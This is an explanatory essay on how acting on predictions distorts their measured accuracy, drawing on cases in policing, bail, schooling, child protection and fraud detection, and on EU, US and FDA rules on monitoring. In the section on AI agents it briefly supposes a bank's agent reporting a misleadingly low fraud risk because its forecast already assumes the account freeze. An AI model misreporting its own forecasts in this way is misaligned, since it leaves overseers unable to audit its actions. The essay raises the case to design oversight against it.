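In March 2013, Chicago's police headquarters sent district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered likely to be involved in gun violence. The first version of the model behind the list counted how many homicide victims each person was linked to through shared arrests, either directly or through one other person.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They compared people on the list with people who were not on it but had similar scores and arrest histories. This was possible because headquarters chose people separately for each district and used some discretion, rather than simply taking the highest scores in the city.

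| Outcome in the following year | Likelihood compared with similar people not on the list | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Being murdered | 1.04 times | No |
| Being shot | 0.80 times | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | Yes |

The last row compares people with similar risk, so the difference measures the effect of being on the list, not how well the list predicted who would shoot someone. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Being on the list could therefore lead to an arrest without affecting who fired the gun. Counting such an arrest as a correct prediction would credit the model for the officers' choice of where to look.

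This is one of the few cases in which researchers have found that flagging people changed the record an evaluator might use to judge the flag. The numbers are small, though. Police arrested nine listed people for shootings, compared with five in the matched group, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.7.

Saunders and colleagues also considered whether the extra police attention had provoked shootings. They thought this unlikely, because they had heard of no such surge and additional contact with officers didn't account for the arrests. They knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. One of those shootings happened before the list existed, so the list can't have caused it, though it may have led to the arrest.

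The list did not reduce violence either. After its introduction, homicides in the city fell by about four a month, but they had already been falling. When the researchers repeated the calculation as though the list had started in each of the previous six months, they found an even larger drop every time.

This null result is a weak test of prevention because the police attempted little of it. Commanders had no practical guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of their presentations at management meetings didn't mention the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it.

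The first version also had little predictive accuracy that protecting people on the list could have hidden. Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year were on the list. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, officers who used the list to find suspects would have inflated it.

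The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the risk model. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. By 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, including everyone the police had arrested in a four-year period, but not people who had been shot and never arrested.

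The later versions could have created a self-fulfilling loop, in which a high score led to an arrest and the arrest raised the score. Arrests raised scores even if no conviction followed, officers cited scores in arrest reports, and commanders could use scores to help select people for tougher prosecution. The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. It couldn't have happened between August 2016 and January 2019, because the department didn't update the scores during that time. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

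### Patrols sent to predicted places

Forecasts of burglary and car theft are easier to check, since most reports come from victims and don't depend on an officer being nearby. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested an algorithm against police crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. For each shift, the algorithm and an analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map, each covering about a city block.

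The researchers tested how well the algorithm predicted crime separately from how patrolling its boxes affected crime. In Kent, officers never received the boxes. In one Los Angeles division, a random draw each day decided whether officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's, and the researchers judged each set only on the days when officers were using the other. In these tests the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Officers in Los Angeles still patrolled some of the boxes being judged, because about 9% of the boxes overlapped, but that is too few to explain such a large difference.

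To measure influence, the researchers ran the daily draw in three Los Angeles divisions, for 510 days in total. Officers didn't know that there were two kinds of map. With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and by 3.5% on the analysts' days, and only the first figure was statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which sells such forecasts, so this concession goes against their commercial interest.

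Even the 7.4% is weaker evidence than it seems. The draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes, and the estimate depends on how crime varied with patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they had spare time, and they probably had more of it on quiet days, so low crime may have partly caused the extra patrols.

In this trial, officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', so a police force that judged forecasts by arrests would have concluded that the algorithm was clearly better. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in both sets of boxes in two divisions, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. Total arrests in each division didn't increase.

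Brantingham and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two conditions in the racial make-up of those arrested. These results are evidence against the fear that, compared with analysts' maps, the algorithm made officers readier to arrest people or shifted arrests towards minorities. They don't establish whether marking a place leads to more arrests there, because officers had marked places to patrol in both conditions. They also don't refute the urn model of runaway patrols, because these forecasts relied mostly on crimes that residents had reported.

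A trial in Philadelphia came closer to separating the effect of telling officers about a prediction from the effect of acting on it. Researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions, as the US National Institute of Justice describes in *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*. In the first, officers only heard at roll call where the software predicted crime. In the second, a marked car patrolled those areas, and in the third, an unmarked car did. Districts in the fourth policed as usual without the software.

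CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* reports that telling officers which areas were predicted to have crime made no significant difference to property crime. When a marked car patrolled the predicted areas, property crime there was 31% lower than expected. Ratcliffe, who led the research, warns that statistical limitations prevent anyone from saying categorically that the marked cars reduced crime, although results for whole districts also suggested a reduction. The trial did not show that unmarked cars reduced property crime.

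If the 31% is right, the forecasts were self-defeating, but only where a marked car patrolled the predicted areas.

Violent crime was 56% higher in the districts where officers had only heard the predictions at roll call than in the comparison districts. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to see how the announcements could have caused it. With so few districts and several comparisons, chance may be the better explanation, though officers could also have recorded more of the violence that was already happening.

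In another trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, patrolling predicted blocks reduced property crime no more than ordinary hot-spot policing did. According to Saunders and colleagues, the researchers couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong, the trial was too small or some districts hadn't carried out the plan.

### Judges who see a risk score

More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. New Jersey introduced a score statewide in 2017, and pretrial detention fell sharply. But the state also moved away from cash bail at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the score.

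*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem. The judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. In the early data, seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to whether defendants later committed new offences or missed court. A score that barely changes decisions can do little to make its own predictions come true. Its measured accuracy can still mislead, because outcomes are missing for detained defendants.

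The same gap seems to prevent anyone from checking whether the score led to better decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) shows how randomisation makes this check possible. The numbers below are invented, with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 130 |
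| Released and did not offend | 560 | 590 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would not offend if released. A judge who sees the score releases 30 more of these people, and so must detain 30 fewer. The judge also makes ten fewer releases that lead to an offence. The court can therefore tell that the score prevented about 40 mistakes, even though it doesn't know how many of the detained defendants in either group would not have offended.

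When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the judge's real decisions about cash bail, they found that seeing the score did not significantly improve those decisions, and that following the algorithm without a judge would have produced worse ones. The trial covered only one county and one score, and it could have missed a small benefit. It is still better evidence than the state-wide figures, and it does not support the idea that judges simply carry out what a score predicts.

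### Dropout warnings and student advising

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System alerts schools to pupils at risk of not graduating, years before they are due to finish. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of records. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have increased graduation by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

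If the effect was that small, the system's accuracy on the record is close to its predictive validity. In that case, it correctly predicted who was likely to drop out but made little or no difference to them. The researchers also argue that officials could direct help just as efficiently using only the characteristics of schools and districts, because pupils at high risk are concentrated in particular places. An accurate score for each pupil may therefore add little to knowing which schools are struggling.

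The advising trial at Georgia State University found a 7-point rise in graduation, which doesn't contradict the Wisconsin result because the two studies tested different things. Wisconsin schools received a warning and could respond however they chose, or not at all. Students in the Georgia State trial got additional advising that drew on data about their progress. The 7-point rise is the effect of the advising and the data together, and the university might have achieved some or all of it by giving the same advising to students picked without a predictive model.

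The Georgia State evidence is also stronger, because students were assigned at random, while the Wisconsin researchers had to use existing records. The Wisconsin results don't rule out a benefit of a few points, so the two findings don't clearly conflict. School pupils and university students also drop out for different reasons, and a warning that comes years ahead is easier to ignore.

A 7-point gain would have only a moderate effect on a model's measured accuracy. If a group of students had a 50% chance of graduating under ordinary advising, 57% of them would graduate with the programme. A model that predicted 50% would look somewhat too pessimistic but still useful.

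### Child protection, job programmes and fraud

A tool's output can change outcomes only if someone acts on it, and staff often don't. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, based on its estimated benefit to them. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so jobseekers' results couldn't show whether its recommendations were good.

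In child protection, the predicted outcome is often the agency's own decision. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when someone reports a concern about a child, predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A high score can prompt an investigation, which can lead to a removal. A correct prediction may therefore mean that the score reflected real danger, or that it prompted the investigation that led to the removal. The second explanation is plausible, but agreement between scores and removals can neither establish it nor rule it out.

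Vaithianathan and colleagues (2020) tested the tool's scores against an outcome that the agency doesn't decide. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals*, they linked the scores to hospital records and found that children with the highest scores had more injuries than those with low scores. This is good evidence that the tool has some predictive power, since a hospital will treat a broken arm whether or not social workers have a file on the family.

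Checking the tool's predictions against hospital injuries is not a complete test. Investigations may have prevented some injuries, which would make the tool look worse than it is. Families also differ in how readily they take a child to hospital, and neglect may leave no injury to treat. But these errors are different from the ones in removal records, so a tool that predicts both injuries and removals is more credible than one that predicts only removals.

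Fraud detection can fail more simply, when an agency records the prediction as the outcome. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide automatically that claimants had committed fraud. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these decisions and found 93% of them wrong. Until someone appealed or reviewed a case, the agency's files recorded it as fraud, so checking the system against those files would have shown no errors.

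Human investigators prevent that error, but they can't find fraud in claims they never open. Suppose an agency's system flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and staff investigate all 1,000 and find 100 cases of fraud. Since nobody has looked at the other 9,000, the system appears to have caught every case.

Suppose the agency also checks a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged claims and finds 15 cases of fraud. At that rate, about 270 of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, so the system caught only 100 of about 370 cases, or 27%. It does predict fraud better than chance, because 10% of the flagged claims were fraudulent compared with about 3% of the others. A sample of 500 is enough to show this, but the share of fraud caught is still uncertain, somewhere between about 20% and 43%.

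Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already investigates a random sample of benefit claims every year to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. An agency that does this can also run its fraud model on the sampled claims and compare the scores with what investigators find. The investigators should not know the scores.

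## What should an institution record, and what do regulators ask for?

An agency can test its fraud model on a random sample of claims only if it kept the score for every claim, including the ones nobody flagged. To find out how acting on predictions changed outcomes, it also has to know who saw each prediction, what they did about it, what they would have done without it, and what happened afterwards. It needs the dates of any changes in policy or record-keeping too, so that it can compare cases handled and recorded under the same rules.

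### One tenant's file

Suppose a housing association uses a model to predict which tenants will owe more than four weeks' rent in six months' time. Housing officers phone the tenants it flags and offer them a repayment plan. To learn whether this works, the association hides a random half of the flags from the officers. One tenant's file might look like this.

| Entry | This tenant |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 40% risk of owing more than four weeks' rent on 2 September under usual practice. Model version 3.1, sealed on 2 March at 09:00 with the data it used |
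| Disclosure | Random draw: show the flag (50% chance). The officer saw a red "high risk" label on 3 March. Nobody told the tenant |
| Action | Before seeing the label, the officer planned no contact. Phoned on 5 March and agreed a repayment plan |
| Outcome | Two weeks' rent owing on 2 September, according to the rent ledger. The clerk who checked had no access to predictions |
| Changes | None between March and September in who gets a call or what counts as arrears |

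This file alone doesn't show whether the call helped, because the tenant might have kept up with the rent anyway. But suppose the association has 600 such files, with an average predicted risk of 40%.

| | Flag shown | Flag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 300 | 300 |
| Phoned by an officer | 240 | 60 |
| More than four weeks behind after six months | 75 (25%) | 120 (40%) |

The model's predictions were accurate under usual practice. Showing the flags led to 180 more calls and 45 fewer tenants in arrears, or one fewer for every four extra calls. The 15-point difference in the arrears rate is about four times its standard error.

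### What goes wrong when an entry is missing

Some systems overwrite old scores. If the model takes repayment plans into account, the average risk for tenants whose flags were shown might drop from 40% to 25% after the calls. An evaluator who found only the latest scores would see 25% predicted and 25% observed, and would conclude that the model had accurately predicted an outcome that the officers had in fact changed. The version number matters too, because an institution may replace a model before anyone has finished evaluating it, as Chicago's police did.

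If the association doesn't know which flags officers saw, it can only pool the two groups. Of the 600 tenants, 195 fell behind (32.5%), which could mean either that the model overestimates risk or that the calls work. The file should also show how and when the prediction appeared. Liu and colleagues describe a chart for judges that used to mark higher-risk defendants in red, even though their absolute risk was low, and now uses shades of green. If a court made this change without recording the date, an evaluator might attribute a shift in the judges' decisions to a change in the defendants.

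Without a record of what officers would ordinarily have done, an evaluator might credit the 45 prevented cases to all 240 calls. Each 100 calls would then seem to prevent 19 cases instead of 25. The 60 calls in the hidden group show what officers ordinarily do on average, so an association with a holdout group could skip the officer's note about planned contact. Without a holdout group, the note may be the only evidence of usual practice, and it becomes less reliable as officers learn to anticipate the label.

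Because the outcome comes from the ledger, officers' expectations don't affect how it is recorded. If officers who had seen the flags instead judged who was "in serious arrears", their judgments in 30 doubtful cases would be enough to shrink the difference from 15 points to 5, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Finally, suppose that in July the association starts counting only debts of more than eight weeks' rent, and half as many tenants qualify. The rate in the hidden group drops to 20%, and the model, which predicted 40%, seems to have failed. If the association logged the change, an evaluator can go back to the ledger and apply the old definition throughout.

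### What to do when accuracy rises or falls

A rise in accuracy deserves the same checks as a fall, since the cancer centre's AUC rose because more patients were dying. A sensible order is:

1. Count the serious outcomes among people whose treatment has changed. If these have risen sharply, return to the earlier practice while the other checks continue. The model can keep running silently.
2. Look for changes in how staff define, collect or record the outcome, including cases where it is missing.
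3. Check whether the mix of cases has changed.
4. Check whether more staff now see the predictions or act on them, and whether the action itself has changed.
5. Compare predictions with outcomes in the hidden cases, then compare outcomes between the hidden and visible cases.

The first check takes priority because people may be getting hurt. The next three take little effort and may show that something other than a fault in the model caused the change. Only the last separates the model's predictive validity from the effect of using it, and the right response depends on both.

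| Do hidden predictions still match outcomes? | How do people fare when staff see the predictions? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Better | Leave the system alone |
| Yes | No differently | Keep the model, but change how staff see it or what they do about it |
| Yes | Worse | Stop the action. The same model might guide a different one |
| No | Better | Keep using the model while refitting it on hidden cases |
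| No | No better, or worse | Suspend it and run it silently until it improves |

Automatic retraining would be a mistake in the first row, as it was with the heart attack drug. The model would learn the lower risk of 25%, officers might stop phoning, and arrears would then return to 40%. Automatic withdrawal would have the same result sooner. If there are too few hidden cases to fill in the table, the association should wait for more, unless the first check found harm.

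### Who should hold the hidden cases?

A vendor or department that will be judged by the result can distort it without falsifying any numbers. It could hide the flags on the easiest cases, drop people whose outcomes it says it could not establish, or end the experiment when the figures look good. An outside body, such as an audit office or a university, should therefore make the random draw, publish its method of analysis, and only then get the outcomes directly from the ledger.

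The outside body doesn't need tenants' names to check that nobody has altered the predictions. Each day, the association can run its file of predictions through a hash function, which turns the file into a short code, and send only the code. Changing one score would change the code. A matching code proves that the file is the original but not that officers never looked at hidden flags, so the auditor also needs the system's access logs.

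*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless someone revalidates them. It cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. The article argues from such cases and doesn't test its proposals, but a housing association could easily adopt the expiry rule by refusing to quote any accuracy figure more than two years old.

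Outside evaluators also need a legal right to the data. Liu and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Idaho over cuts of 20–30% to disabled people's Medicaid benefits. The state and a private company both invoked trade secrets to withhold the booklet that explained how assessors computed scores, and the plaintiffs' experts had to reverse-engineer the system. An institution can avoid this by requiring access to predictions and scoring rules in the purchase contract.

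### What regulators ask for

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It collects problems raised in three workshops and 87 papers, and sets no requirements. It lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" as a gap, but its examples are mostly about using customers' comments to improve a model. The problem of self-defeating predictions comes up only in one participant's unanswered question about how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects "our monitoring of drift", meaning gradual changes in a model's data or performance.

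The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit, policing and medicine. *Article 15* requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and come with instructions that state their accuracy. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. *Recital 67*, which explains the reasoning behind the rules, describes these loops as a source of bias and discrimination.

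This clause fits the urn model of police patrols but not the cancer centre's model, which was fixed and did harm through patients' treatment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that developers of fixed models may still have to deal with feedback loops, because these can affect the accuracy that Article 15 requires. It also notes that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance, which could mean low variation in a measure such as accuracy. On that reading, a model that nobody acted on would comply easily, but the heart attack model would fall short because the drug worked.

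Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX*) makes the provider, often the vendor, responsible for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider is also the party with the most to gain from a good result. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the system's intended purpose, which the provider itself specifies. A provider could reasonably monitor accuracy alone if it gave the purpose as "predicting arrears", but would have to look at effects if it wrote "reducing arrears". Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, which could include much of what an evaluator of a system like Chicago's would need.

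The Act addresses effects on people mainly after someone has noticed harm. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires institutions to report serious incidents and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties help with sudden failures, but a self-fulfilling prediction is harder to notice because it looks like a success.

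The EU AI Act's logging rules also leave gaps. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It does not generally require them to log the action taken or the outcome. Institutions must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the Allegheny child protection tool, which predicts what will happen within two years.

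Article 26 also requires institutions to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. An institution with a holdout group should give everyone the same notice, because otherwise the notice could cause some of the difference between the groups.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the rules on accuracy, logging and use to 2 December 2027 for areas such as education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The regulation did not postpone Article 72, but until those dates providers have little to check compliance against. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use them to ask for records of actions and for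 outcomes under usual practice.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2025 and Rao and colleagues still cited in March 2026, gives US federal agencies a broader duty. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) quotes its requirement to monitor high-impact AI "for performance and potential adverse impacts". According to the National Law Review, agencies must also assess the expected benefit and the ongoing impacts of use. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that pre-deployment tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes. These requirements cover both accuracy and effects. But measuring an impact requires comparing two conditions, and an agency might only count complaints and still claim to have monitored impacts.

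In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed principles for medicine from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a paper from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The FDA's principles mention monitoring for safety, but seem to focus on monitoring predictive performance. The EMA's paper recommends monitoring only predictive performance. The FDA also uses change-control plans, in which a company sets out in advance how it will modify a model and validate the result. Such a plan could prevent careless updates, but if it uses a drop in AUC as the trigger for retraining, it commits the company to a response that may be wrong.

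| Source | Force in December 2026 | Accuracy | Effects on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-4 | Sets no requirements | Discusses how to monitor it | Discusses wider impacts, without a method for separating them from accuracy |
| EU AI Act | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Required mainly as reports of risks and serious incidents |
| M-25-21 | Issued in 2025 for federal agencies | Required | Required, as benefits and adverse impacts |
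| FDA and EMA documents, as reviewed in 2025 | Guidance | Main focus | Safety in general terms (FDA) |

### AI agents that act on their own predictions

When a housing officer sees a flag and phones the tenant two days later, the flag and the call have separate dates. An AI agent can forecast and act within a second, and may never record the forecast. Suppose a bank's agent freezes accounts that it expects fraudsters to use. The log would show a freeze and no fraud whether the agent was protecting customers or freezing accounts at random.

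The bank can separate the forecast from the freeze by making the agent submit its forecast to another program before that program lets it freeze an account. The program can also refuse a small random share of requests, or send them to a human if leaving the account open is too risky. The forecast form has to ask what the risk would be if nobody intervened. Otherwise, an agent about to freeze an account might report a 2% risk because its forecast assumes the freeze.

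Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* suggests checking that an agent logs every decision point and that the logs can survive tampering. When several agents share the work, the forecast and the action may end up in different logs. Participants in NIST's workshops named fragmented logging as a barrier. A common case number would at least let an evaluator match the forecast with the action.

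Evaluators can sometimes estimate how likely an agent was to make a particular choice by rerunning the decision. Rao and colleagues note that an agent may produce different results when given the same task twice. If the bank saved everything the agent had access to, it could rerun a decision 20 times in an isolated copy of the system. If the agent froze the account in 16 of those runs, its chance of leaving the account open was about one in five, so an account it did leave open can represent five similar ones in the weighting method described earlier. The bank can do this with an agent because it can store all the agent's inputs, whereas nurses also respond to things nobody wrote down. The method doesn't work if the agent makes the same choice every time, or if the bank no longer has the version that made the original decision.

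### The case against heavy requirements

Keeping the association's 600 files would take only 50 hours, at five minutes each. Hiding the flags is more serious, because about 45 tenants fell into arrears who would have avoided it if officers had seen their flags. Once the association knows that the calls work, it should hide only as many flags as it needs to notice if that changes.

Liu and colleagues want institutions to count the full cost of owning a system, because the money could pay for something else, such as more housing officers. That cost includes monitoring. If monitoring makes the system too expensive, the association could phone every tenant who misses a payment instead of using the model. Approval can also be slow. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the rules on human subjects.

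Requiring a small institution to run its own experiment would be pointless because it flags too few cases. Detecting a drop from 45% to 40% takes about 3,060 flagged cases, so an agency with 40 a year would need more than 75 years. But if 77 similar agencies kept the same five entries and each hid a random half of its flags, they could pool enough cases in one year.

The privacy objection is serious because these files connect a prediction about a person with everything that happened to them afterwards. A stored "high risk" label could reach a future landlord and become self-fulfilling in a new way. Liu and colleagues warn that tracking individuals can do extreme social harm, and suggest that population statistics may sometimes be enough. An institution can also store names separately from predictions, and delete individual files once the outcomes are recorded and the auditor has finished.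 European data protection law can require deletion sooner than the AI Act's six months.

These burdens are easiest to justify when an action, such as detaining a defendant or withdrawing treatment, can do serious harm and nobody knows whether it helps. If the association used its model only to estimate next year's total arrears, and no officer saw a tenant's score, it would need to keep only the predictions, the outcomes and a note of any change in how it counts arrears.
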